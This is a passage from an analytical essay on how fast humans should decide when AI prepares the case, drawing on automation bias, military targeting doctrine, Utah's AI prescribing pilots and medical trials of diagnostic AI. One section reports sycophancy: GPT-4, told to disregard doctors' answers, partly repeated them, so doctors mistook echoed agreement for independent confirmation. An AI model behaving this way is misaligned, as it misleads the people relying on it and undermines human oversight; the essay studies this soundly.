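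Generative AI is even less like the automation tested in these experiments. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, point out that it automates all four functions at once, on any subject, for people with no training. Researchers established the lumberjack effect with people who were trained for one bounded task, though many were students. It is not known whether the effect is weaker, stronger or different with generative AI. A bank that asks a chatbot to summarize the baker's file may also get a recommendation, and so cross from preparation into decision without intending to.

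The argument from breakdowns is therefore a reason for caution about letting AI choose, and too weak to carry the case alone.

### "Could we" and "should we"

Another reason to leave judgment to people is the kind of question they have to answer. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes British targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser considers the question "could we strike it in compliance with international law" and a policy adviser answers a different one, "should we?"

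The legal question is demanding but has established rules, whereas no fixed rule settles the policy question. Summers imagines a senior commander, responsible for scores of coalition deaths, in a compound in a crowded district. A strike would be legal, but it might anger a third party whose support is needed for an eventual settlement, divide the coalition, or lose the cooperation of local people who supply intelligence.

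Banks face a milder version of this problem. Software can establish that lending policy allows a $200,000 loan to the baker, but whether the bank should make the loan may depend on how willing it is to finance a second bakery on a street where another of its borrowers already runs one.

Grove and Meehl's point about prediction applies here too, since an AI might forecast an ally's anger better than a policy adviser could. But two advisers who accept the same forecast can still disagree about how much that anger matters compared with the commander's death. No later event will show which of them was right, so nobody can build the record of success that justified trusting Meehl's formulas. This argument reserves less of judgment for people than supporters of slow decisions often suppose, because it covers only the weighing of outcomes, and the forecasts could still go to whoever makes them best.

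An army also can't simply give "could we" to the machine and keep "should we" for itself, because the law of war requires that harm to civilians be proportionate to the military advantage, and comparing the two is already a judgment. Summers, who doesn't propose such a split, argues that Western militaries cannot keep their present standard of human oversight and also select targets at machine speed, so they should redesign the oversight. Allied governments should agree which judgments stay human before they fully integrate the systems, and should use the same technology to improve the quality of review. For example, an AI might show the policy adviser how people in the district reacted to earlier strikes.

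### Someone to answer for the act

If no later event can prove a choice right, it matters more who made it and whether they can defend it. A baker whose application fails can ask the bank why, and citizens can ask a government why it bombed a compound. Summers sees democratic accountability and independent scrutiny of the use of force as part of what made the Western alliance worth joining.

People can fairly answer for an act only if they could have refused it. To refuse it sensibly, they must understand the case, and that takes time. A loan officer who approves a memo in six seconds can later read its reasons aloud to the baker, but those reasons were not the officer's own. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* raises the same worry about military commanders. It warns that misidentified targets, greater collateral damage and unintended escalation can follow "even where a human remains formally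 in control", and its first recommendation is to establish meaningful human accountability.

Unlike the argument from breakdowns, this one would hold even if AI made fewer mistakes than people. But if an AI alone errs in 10 of 1,000 cases and human review raises that to 20, ten more people suffer a wrong decision so that somebody can answer for every decision. Some people would accept that for prison sentences but not for insulin doses.

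Instead, a board can answer for a general rule when cases are similar, as many loans are. This works badly for the compound, because no rule approved in advance could account for that particular district, ally and week. Accountability is therefore a reason to judge individual cases slowly mainly when the cases differ from one another.

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends that Congress set a minimum decision window for autonomous lethal engagement. But a window protects an officer's attention to each case only if cases don't overlap. If twenty cases share the same ten-minute window, one officer has an average of thirty seconds to think about each, even though every case waits the full ten minutes.

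### Is the decision still slow, and still the person's own?

All three grounds depend on a person being free to reach a different decision from the one a finished file suggests. That freedom requires time, among other things, and people keep that time only if the organisation limits the number of files.

Giving people time to decide may not be enough. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, argues that the scarcest resource in a military headquarters is no longer time but "the willingness to say no". Petrov had that willingness. His machine had retrieved and synthesized the information, and he was valuable because he didn't believe the result. An officer who has an entire morning but knows the baker only through the AI's memo may have no grounds for similar doubt.

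This arrangement requires people to decide independently and without haste, so researchers need to test whether they still do when AI speeds up the preparation. Haste is easier to measure, because researchers can compare how many minutes people spend on each decision before and after the AI is introduced. To test independence, they can give people the same case with and without the AI's preparation, or plant an error in the preparation, and see how far people's decisions follow it.

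## The case for setting the pace by stakes and reversibility

Under a policy of fast preparation and slow decisions, the loan officer spends a full morning on every file, from a $500 overdraft to the seizure of the baker's building. People who would rather set the pace by how serious a mistake would be think this wastes the morning on the overdraft and may still be too hasty about the building. The officer could study the foreclosure file for hours and never learn that the baker had found a buyer who would repay the loan, because the software assembled the file in four seconds without input from anyone who knew about the buyer.

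On this view, the pace of a decision should depend on its stakes and reversibility rather than on the stage it has reached. A low-stakes, reversible decision can be fast throughout, including its authorization, while a high-stakes, irreversible one may need slow retrieval as well as slow judgment.

### One-way and two-way doors

The best-known version comes from Jeff Bezos, who compared decisions to doors in Amazon's shareholder letter for 2015, when he was chief executive (reprinted in Farnam Street's *Unconventional and Determined*, 2024). Type 1 decisions are one-way doors, "consequential and irreversible or nearly irreversible", and Bezos wants people to make them slowly and after much consultation. Type 2 decisions are two-way doors that can be reversed, so a small group or one person with good judgment should make them quickly. Bezos thought most decisions were Type 2, and Amazon still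 calls the distinction a long-held philosophy in a later shareholder letter.

Bezos worried more about needless slowness than about haste. Business Insider's *Jeff Bezos* quotes his warning that large organisations tend to use the heavy process even for reversible decisions, which makes them slow, timid and less inventive. A year later, in a letter on Amazon's website, he advised making most decisions with about 70 percent of the information one wants, provided one is good at noticing and correcting bad decisions. These are a manager's rules of thumb rather than research findings.

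Ariño (2025), in *How I use artificial intelligence to make better decisions in business*, sorts decisions by a longer list of features, which he takes from a 2019 paper by Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh. He would leave airline prices to an algorithm because they change constantly and there are thousands of similar options. He wants AI to be one adviser among several when a company chooses a chief executive. He also mentions a car-hire company that let an algorithm dismiss drivers, could not justify the dismissals and had to take several of them back. The company could reverse those decisions, but only at a cost.

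Regulators use the idea too. Utah temporarily exempts companies from state rules so they can test AI under supervision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that officials become less willing to allow a test as the possible harm becomes larger and harder to undo.

### What another hour is worth

A small model makes the view more exact. Suppose that someone who acts after *t* hours has a chance *e*(*t*) of making a mistake, that the mistake would cost *L* dollars, and that each hour of delay costs *c* dollars. The expected cost of waiting is then

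*L* × *e*(*t*) + *c* × *t*

Another hour spent on a decision is worthwhile as long as it lowers the expected loss from a mistake by more than *c*, the loss from an hour's delay.

Let the chance of a mistake start at 10 percent and shrink at a steady rate, so that *e*(*t*) = 0.1 × exp(−*kt*). The number *k* measures how quickly work on the case removes error. At *k* = 0.5, an hour removes about 39 percent of whatever error remains. The best wait is

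*t* = ln(0.1 × *k* × *L* ÷ *c*) ÷ *k*

unless 0.1 × *k* × *L* is no larger than *c*, in which case it is best to act at once. The table uses invented figures and supposes that AI raises *k* from 0.5 to 5.

| Decision | *L* | *c* | *k* | Best wait | Chance of a mistake by then | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grave | $100,000 | $500 | 0.5 | 4.6 hours | 1% | $3,303 |
| Grave, with AI | $100,000 | $500 | 5 | 0.9 hours | 0.1% | $561 |
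| Minor | $5,000 | $500 | 0.5 | none | 10% | $500 |
| Minor, with AI | $5,000 | $500 | 5 | 19 minutes | 2% | $261 |
| Emergency | $100,000 | $20,000 | 0.5 | none | 10% | $10,000 |
| Emergency, with AI | $100,000 | $20,000 | 5 | 11 minutes | 4% | $7,665 |

The grave decision and the emergency have the same stakes. The grave decision gets a wait of 4.6 hours and the emergency gets none only because delay does more harm in an emergency. So high stakes alone are not a reason to go slowly.

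AI cuts the wait for the grave decision by four fifths. It doesn't cut it further because most of an hour of checking still saves more than it costs. In the other two cases, AI makes the decision slower. Without AI, investigating a $5,000 matter costs more than it saves, so it makes sense to guess. With AI, a few minutes of investigation can remove most of the error, so it becomes worth doing.

Reversibility affects the best wait through *L*. Suppose a mistake costs $100,000 if it stands and $1,000 if someone notices and undoes it. If the bank catches 96 percent of such mistakes, the average loss is about $5,000 and the officer can act at once. If it catches only half, the average loss is $50,500 and the best wait is 3.2 hours. The benefit of reversibility therefore depends on how reliably the bank checks the results of its decisions, which is the condition Bezos attached to his 70 percent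 rule.

The 70 percent threshold suits some decisions better than others. If the share of information means the share of the initial error that work has removed, the best stopping point for the grave decision without AI is 90 percent. Seventy percent would be right if the loss at stake were about $33,000.

### Limits of the model

The formula counts hours of useful work. Leaving a file in an inbox for eight days adds to the harm from delay without removing any errors. An hour spent reviewing one file also delays the others, so in a busy department *c* has to include the harm to everyone further back in the queue.

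Delay rarely does the same harm every hour. If a landlord will hold the baker's second shop until Friday, the bank loses little by thinking until Thursday night, but by Saturday the shop is gone. Missing the lease is then as irreversible as making a bad loan, which people overlook when they treat waiting as the safe, reversible option.

More time also won't prevent every error. Suppose 2 percent of grave decisions would go wrong however long people studied the file, perhaps because the AI and its checkers all rely on the same mistaken valuation. The best wait is still 4.6 hours, but the expected cost rises by $2,000. A second valuation might help.

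The formula also doesn't determine which stage should get the hours. The natural extension is to spend each hour where it removes the most error, which for the foreclosure could mean telephoning the baker instead of rereading the memo. A missing fact can do as much damage as an error of judgment. This is the main disagreement with people who would speed up all preparation, because they assume that only errors of judgment are worth an hour of human time.

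Finally, nobody knows *L*, *k* or the starting chance of a mistake very precisely, and many people would refuse to put a price on a death. The model is therefore more useful for comparing decisions than for timing any one of them.

### Slowing down when the prediction is uncertain

In the table, every case starts with the same 10 percent chance of a mistake, but real cases differ. With the grave decision's other figures and no AI, a case that starts at 1 percent warrants no wait, and one that starts at 40 percent warrants 7.4 hours. A bank that could tell such cases apart would use its time better.

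Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, analyse a way of doing so that they call *selective friction*. A statistical model predicts whether a borrower will default and gives the probability *p*. The system converts this into entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 0 when the prediction is certain either way and 1 when the chances are even. The loan officer always sees the prediction, but when entropy reaches a threshold, a yellow flag appears beside it. With a threshold of 0.9, a flag would appear when the predicted chance of default was between about 32 and 68 percent. A prediction of 10 percent has an entropy of 0.47, so it would not be flagged. The alternative design, selective abstention, hides uncertain predictions and leaves the officer to decide those cases unaided.

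Sargeant and colleagues prefer the flag mainly for legal reasons. Lenders have less data on some groups, so predictions about them tend to be less certain. Under abstention, members of these groups would go to manual review more often, wait longer and depend more on which officer reviewed their application. That may be unlawful under the UK's Equality Act 2010, which restricts neutral rules that put a protected group at a disadvantage. Selective friction, by contrast, keeps everyone in the same process.

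The flags would still fall more often on the same people, and an officer might treat one as a reason to refuse. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about the case where the model tentatively predicts that the baker will repay, but the officer sees the yellow flag and turns her down. They cite evidence that most human overrides are no better than random or favour people who already have an advantage. Their work is a legal argument without an experiment, and they call the effect on the quality of decisions uncertain.

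An entropy threshold also misses cases where the model is confidently wrong. Entropy doesn't measure stakes either, so a bank that used one threshold everywhere would flag a doubtful overdraft and a doubtful foreclosure alike. Sargeant and colleagues want a separate threshold for each use. A bank that followed them could set a lower threshold where mistakes do more harm, and so flag more of those cases.

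### Speeding up as a record builds

A model's estimate of its own uncertainty matters less when people have a record of how its decisions turned out. Utah is trying to build such a record for Nolla Health's AI system, which prescribes acne treatment. An adult fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone, and in 10 to 15 minutes the AI produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a first prescription.

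Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, physicians must approve every prescription before the patient receives it. From then until the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews each one afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample, though accounts differ on how often. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly checks, while the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes monthly audits of at least 10 percent of prescriptions.

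According to *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Lund, 2026), the company needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state to advance its pilot. The first stage must also last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. A severe adverse event sends the pilot back to full physician review.

So the physician at first authorizes prescriptions and later only audits ones that patients are already using. This is tolerable because the state set limits beforehand. The AI can choose only among a few creams and gels, and a patient who reacts badly can usually stop using one. It may not prescribe isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, and it must block or hand over anyone who is under 18, pregnant or severely affected. The record determines how much review a prescription gets, but only within a range that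 officials had already chosen because the stakes were low.

The record from the early stages can reveal common harms but will probably miss rare ones, which is another reason to limit those stages to mild drugs. If one patient in 100 had a serious reaction, there would still be a 37 percent chance that none of the first 100 patients had one. For a reaction that affected one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases among 500 patients would be 61 percent.

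Physicians' agreement with the AI is also weaker evidence than it looks. The two physicians in the first stage review each prescription independently, but both are reviewing the AI's proposal, so automation bias could raise the agreement rate without improving the prescriptions. Physicians also disagree among themselves. In slides for the state medical board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that clinicians agreed with an earlier system, which renews existing prescriptions, as often as they agreed with each other. Once agreement reaches that level, a higher rate would not show that the AI was any better.

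A system's record on one kind of case may also be weak evidence about another. The renewal system, made by Doctronic, could originally leave full review after 250 prescriptions of any kind, but the state has since changed the agreement to require 250 for each group of medications. The Utah Department of Commerce set stricter terms for another company, Legion Health, requiring more than 98 percent agreement on its first 250 requests, which a physician reviews beforehand, and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000, which a physician reviews afterwards.

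All this takes time. About three months after Doctronic's launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* still listed the pilot in its first phase, with no serious safety incidents reported and no robust evidence of benefit. A company that replaces its model every few months might have to restart the phases before completing them.

### Sorting before the facts are in

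People can sort decisions by stakes only if they know the stakes, and they often learn them only by retrieving the relevant information. This applies even to prescription renewals, which sound routine. One doctor told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that after six months a patient's history or situation has often changed, and the American Medical Association warns that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes". The Doctronic pilot's first list of routine cases was too long, and the pilot has since dropped several drugs over safety concerns, including one for irregular heartbeats.

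The best way to handle a wrong first guess about stakes is to sort cases more than once. In Utah, patients answer questions about side effects, allergies and other drugs before an AI system renews a prescription, and the system must refer the case to a physician if the answers conflict or suggest a complication. The first guess therefore affects only how the case starts. The director of Utah's AI office told the Inquirer that Doctronic, one of these systems, has if anything been too cautious and often refers uncontroversial cases to doctors. It is better to err in that direction, although each needless referral takes a doctor's time.

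A class of decisions can also be worth making quickly even if a few of them are grave. At $500 an hour and without AI, acting at once is best in the model whenever the average loss is below $10,000. If most decisions in a class would cost $5,000 when wrong and a few would cost $100,000, acting at once on all of them remains best until about one in 19 is grave. A cheap check that picked out the grave ones would do better still, but it has to test for the right thing. A questionnaire that asks about pregnancy, for example, will miss a patient who doesn't yet know she is pregnant.

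### Small decisions that add up

Suppose a bank makes 1,000 small loans, each with a 10 percent chance of a mistake that costs $5,000. The expected loss is $500,000 whether or not the mistakes are related. If they are unrelated, the bank will make about 100 of them and almost never more than 130. If one faulty assumption in its software would spoil all 1,000 loans, the bank has a 90 percent chance of losing nothing and a 10 percent chance of losing $5 million. A bank with $2 million to spare could absorb the unrelated mistakes but would fail if the shared one occurred, and nobody could tell from a single loan which kind of risk the bank faced.

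This is a serious objection to sorting cases one at a time, and using the same AI for every case strengthens it. Defenders can answer that the high-stakes decision is the choice of lending rule, which the board should make slowly before software applies the rule quickly. Utah's officials work roughly this way. Outside clinicians review a proposal, and most applicants revise theirs several times, before the AI can prescribe in minutes. Similarly, Bezos recalls that letting outside sellers compete on Amazon's own product pages was one big decision that set up hundreds of smaller ones.

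The bank can also cap the total it lends by the fast route, much as exchanges halt trading after a steep fall. A cap works only if someone adds up the loans that share a risk. Fifty loans to bakeries may fit within the limit for small businesses even though all fifty depend on the price of flour. When different organisations make the small decisions, there may be nobody who can add them up.

### Who gets to call a decision minor

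Anyone who wants speed has a motive to classify a decision as minor. Nolla, which sells its service from $4.99 a month, calls acne treatment "low risk". The description is reasonable, but the company would have a motive to use it even if it weren't. UK law creates a similar temptation. Sargeant and colleagues explain that the law, as amended by a 2025 act, allows most fully automated decisions, subject to safeguards such as a right to contest the result, but that these safeguards do not apply when a human is meaningfully involved. A lender could try to avoid them by adding a reviewer who barely looks at the decisions.

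The usual remedy is to have someone else classify the decisions. In Utah, a company may propose its safety benchmarks, but the AI office and the regulator for the relevant profession must approve them. The public agreements list the excluded drugs and patients in advance, and officials write them so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer cases to doctors. Developers of AI agents can similarly list in advance the reversible actions that an agent may take alone.

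Someone still has to decide what counts as routine. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, and warned against letting "AI or other financial motivations" override the duty to patients. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They added that the state had no interest in any company's profits. But neither side is a neutral judge of what is routine, because the law that created the state's AI office also charges it with fostering innovation, and the board's members belong to a profession whose work the software might replace. Discussing the acne pilot with ASCO AI in Oncology, law professor Sara Gerke added that a state can waive only its own rules, and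 that the system may also need federal approval as a medical device.

People also have motives to exaggerate stakes. A manager who fears blame can call every decision grave, which causes the slowness that Bezos complained about. An organisation can check for both faults by following up a random sample of its decisions and comparing the harm from each mistake with how the decision was classified. If serious mistakes keep turning up among the decisions it called minor, it is rushing too many decisions. It is delaying decisions unnecessarily if even the mistakes among those it handled slowly are easy to undo.

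## Does fast preparation leave the doctor's judgment intact? Evidence from medicine

Medical researchers routinely track the outcomes of decisions, and they can randomly assign patients or doctors to groups with or without AI. Recent trials of this kind cover most of the steps between a patient's arrival and a doctor's decision. Their main difficulty is that a doctor who agrees with an AI may have followed it or may have reached the same conclusion independently.

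### An interview before the consultation

Many patients in China go straight to a hospital specialist without a referral, so the specialist knows almost nothing about them when the visit starts. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients on their phones while they wait. After an interview of about three and a half minutes, PreA wrote the specialist a report with the patient's history, one to three possible diagnoses, and suggested tests and treatments. The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients of 111 specialists to use PreA on their own, use it with help from staff, or see the specialist without it.

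Consultations lasted 4.41 minutes on average without PreA and 3.14 minutes with it, and help from staff made no difference. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading PreA's report and 4 seconds reading the control patients' report, which gave only age and sex, so the net saving was a little over a minute per patient. Patients who had used PreA rated their doctors as more attentive (3.87 against 3.36 on a five-point scale), though they knew which group they were in.

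PreA does more than prepare, because its report also recommends tests and treatments, and a doctor could anchor on those recommendations. Tao and colleagues looked for signs of this in 876 of the doctors' notes. They trained a classifier to tell whether a note concerned a patient who had used PreA, and it did no better than chance. The doctors also recorded similar numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments for patients who had used PreA and those who had not. The researchers call this "compelling evidence" that doctors did not simply adopt what the AI wrote.

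That seems too strong, because the classifier could easily miss PreA's influence. A doctor who accepts PreA's suggestion of bronchitis writes a note that looks like any other note about bronchitis. The researchers also had doctors read the report on the patient's phone so that nobody could paste it into the notes. Between a quarter and a third of the entries that the researchers wanted to compare with PreA's reports were blank. Where doctors did write something, they rarely contradicted PreA, with disagreements in 2.8 to 5.7 percent of cases, depending on the part of the note. Nobody knows how often the same doctors would have agreed with a report they had not read. Of the 72 doctors who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features, so they were at least paying attention to them. The trial did not check whether the diagnoses were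 right.

Doctors in the trial may have used the minute saved per consultation to see more patients. They saw 28.5 patients per shift, about 15 percent more than the 24.8 seen by comparable colleagues outside the trial. This comparison was not randomised, and doctors who join a trial may be quicker to begin with. But if the figures are taken at face value, the extra patients account for nearly all the saved time. If the colleagues' consultations were as long as those of the control patients, the colleagues spent about 109 minutes per shift with patients. The doctors in the trial spent about 107 minutes on consultations and reports together, assuming that two thirds of their patients used PreA, the most the design allowed.

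The hospitals appear to have used the time saved on preparation to hold more consultations, each of them shorter. This may well be the best use of the time where people wait over half an hour for four minutes with a specialist. Supporters of slow human decisions, however, want the saved time to go to the person making the decision.

### Sorting scans

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the MASAI trial, in which an AI score determined how many radiologists read each woman's images. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. The AI also helped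 radiologists spot suspicious areas. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or the usual one.

Single readers might have missed more cancers, which doctors would then have found between screening rounds. Doctors found 1.55 of these interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI. The difference could be due to chance, but AI is unlikely to have raised the rate by more than 18 percent, which is within the 20 percent increase the researchers had decided in advance to accept. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent.

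Two features of screening help to explain why less reading did no visible harm. The radiologists saved time on the images least likely to show cancer, where a second reading was least useful. And a screening programme invites a fixed population, so quicker reading did not bring in more mammograms the way faster work brought more patients to the Chinese specialists. The sorting was far from perfect. In a retrospective comparison of an older and a newer version of one AI model, the older version gave its top score to only 87.1 percent of the cancers that screening had found. About one cancer in eight would therefore have gone to a single reader instead of two. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so some of the additional cancers it found might never have harmed anyone.

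In stroke care, the purpose of triage is to start treatment sooner. When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, doctors can often remove it through a catheter (thrombectomy), but the benefit shrinks as time passes. Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues switched on software that looks for such clots at four hospitals around Houston, one hospital after another (*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, 2023). The software alerted the whole stroke team by phone within minutes of a scan. Patients typically waited about 100 minutes from arrival to thrombectomy, and among the 243 patients studied, the wait was 11.2 minutes shorter with the software on.

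It is unclear how much of this came from the AI. The app also gave the team a shared message channel, and staff may have worked faster because colleagues could now see what they were doing. After 90 days, 42 percent of the patients treated while the software was in use could live independently, compared with 32 percent of those treated before. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to show how much 11 minutes affect patients' outcomes. Deaths fell from 31 to 13 percent, a drop the researchers could not readily explain.

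Studies of similar software also show faster treatment without clear evidence of better health. *CATalyze-AI* compared 265 patients treated before and after two hospitals adopted a clot detector. These hospitals had to send patients elsewhere for thrombectomy, and a remote neurologist decided whom to transfer. Thrombectomy began about 31 minutes sooner, but the time from arrival to the transfer request hardly changed, so most of the gain came after the decision the software was meant to speed up. In *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system*, patients at primary stroke centres went from scan to treatment 21 minutes faster, with no difference in clinical outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* describes a tool for flagging brain haemorrhages that did not speed up radiologists' reports.

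### Advice during the consultation

An AI can also advise while the doctor is still talking to the patient. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, all difficult cases. In 140 of these, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and further questions to ask. Doctors could name up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among them in 62.3 percent of consultations without the assistant and 74.6 percent with it.

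The researchers avoided the problem that weakened the analysis of PreA's notes by also running the assistant, with its suggestions hidden, during the other 120 consultations. This showed how often unaided doctors made the same mistakes as the AI. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could not see its suggestion still gave the same wrong diagnosis 38.8 percent of the time, compared with 55.8 percent for doctors who could see it. Without the hidden suggestions, an observer might have blamed the AI for the full 55.8 percent, but the AI appears to account for at most 17 percentage points of that. This estimate is uncertain because only 98 consultations involved a wrong suggestion, and the data are compatible with anything from a small reduction in shared errors to an increase of 37 points.

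Consultations took 10.7 percent longer with the assistant (364 seconds versus 329). This assistant gave the doctor more to consider during the consultation, whereas PreA had answered many of the doctor's questions beforehand.

The assistant seemed to help most with the hardest cases, and doctors did 7.7 points worse with it on the easiest quarter. This is weak evidence for using AI selectively, because the researchers defined a case as easy if unaided doctors had done well on it in the same experiment. Some of those doctors were probably lucky, which makes the assisted ones look worse by comparison. The doctors were also not allowed to look anything up, so the trial compares AI help with no help. The paper lists Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, among the authors' affiliations.

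### When the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial that tested whether doctors follow errors planted in AI recommendations. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, or ignore them and use ordinary reference works. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

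These doctors scored 73.3 percent on average, against 84.9 percent for those whose recommendations had no planted errors. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points. Only half their cases contained planted errors, so the loss on those cases was presumably about 28 points. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), doctors earned points for the final diagnosis, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and sensible next steps, so one bad recommendation could lose them points in several places.

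In this experiment, training and freedom to ignore the AI did not protect doctors from bad advice. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors do worse with bad advice than with no advice. It also doesn't show how often they would get bad advice in practice. If sound advice added 10 points to a doctor's score and faulty advice took away 28, the AI would lower the average score only if it were wrong in more than about 26 percent of cases. Even with a lower error rate, the AI could harm patients if it tends to be wrong about the most dangerous diseases.

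How the AI presents its advice also seems to affect doctors' judgment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. GPT-4 gave one group a single diagnosis, another a ranked list of five, and a third a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. A control group worked without AI. When both the AI's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave its top diagnosis 80 percent of the time, while those in the other two AI groups gave the AI's diagnosis about 30 percent of the time.

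This is surprising, because doctors list alternatives to avoid fixing on one disease. However, GPT-4's first choice was wrong on seven of the 20 cases when it produced a list, on five when it gave a single answer and on four when it set out its reasoning. The groups therefore faced different errors, and some may have been more tempting than others. The radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points above the control group.

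### Who should answer first

If doctors anchor on what they see first, an obvious remedy is to make them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which researchers have also tested outside medicine. Three medical trials offer evidence on this remedy.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared doctors who read an AI's analysis before answering with doctors who answered first. Seventy American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Those who answered first pasted the case and their answers into the system, then decided whether to revise their answers. In both groups, the AI could set out where its analysis and the doctor's agreed and disagreed.

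In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. They answered four questions and could change each answer after consulting GPT-4. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists in France, attempted difficult kidney cases. Those in the AI group answered, read a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and answered again.

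| Trial | Who answered first | Score without AI | Score with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | AI | 75% | 85% | 87% or 90% |
| Everett and colleagues | Doctor | 75% | 82% | 87% or 90% |
| Goh and colleagues, male patient | Doctor | 47% | 65% | not reported |
| Goh and colleagues, female patient | Doctor | 63% | 80% | not reported |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Doctor | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

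Everett and colleagues report a score for AI alone of 87 percent in their results and 90 percent in their abstract. Both figures are higher than the scores of either group of doctors, but not by a statistically significant margin.

Doctors who answered first were willing to change their minds, but the chest-pain case shows that this is not always good. At first, only 12 percent of the doctors correctly chose to send the patient to the emergency department, while 62 percent wanted a stress test within two or three days. GPT-4 steered many of them towards the emergency department. But when Goh and colleagues repeated the question in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test, which might have reinforced the same doctors' mistake.

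Answering before seeing the AI's analysis did not make doctors more accurate either. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the two orders differed by three points, which could be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. They also took about a minute less per case, though that difference was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed instructions.

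One reason may be that the AI anchored on the doctors' answers. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues checked whether all three of the doctor's diagnoses also appeared in the AI's list, which was meant to be independent. All three appeared in 48 percent of the cases where the doctor had answered first, but in only 3 percent of the others. The AI had been told to disregard the doctor's answers, but it had already read them. Everett and colleagues link this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. A doctor in this position believes the AI has independently confirmed the diagnosis, when it has partly repeated what the doctor said.

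The doctors who went second seem to have kept some views of their own, because if they had copied the AI's list, they would have matched it far more often than 3 percent of the time.

It is easy to stop the AI from anchoring on the doctor, because each can answer before seeing the other's answer. Bentegeac and colleagues fixed GPT-5's suggestions in advance, so no clinician's answer could influence them. A hospital could run the AI on the patient's file alone and withhold the result until the doctor has written down a diagnosis.

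In Bentegeac and colleagues' study, clinicians gave their own answer before seeing GPT-5's independent suggestion. In 178 cases the clinician's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, and clinicians corrected themselves in 85 of them. Of 69 correct first answers, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 appear to include cases where GPT-5 agreed with the clinician, so clinicians probably resisted bad advice less often than this suggests. Still, clinicians who had answered first rarely gave up a correct answer. They also kept more than half of the wrong answers that GPT-5 could have fixed, and so finished almost 20 points behind GPT-5 alone.

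In the same trial, clinicians in the AI group had the right diagnosis in 25.4 percent of cases before they saw any suggestion, compared with 37.2 percent in the group that never got AI help. The two groups had similar backgrounds. The difference may be chance, but a likely explanation is that people put less effort into their first answer when they know help is coming. If so, doctors whose hospital requires a first answer could give a careless one and have little judgment of their own to defend when the AI's answer appears.

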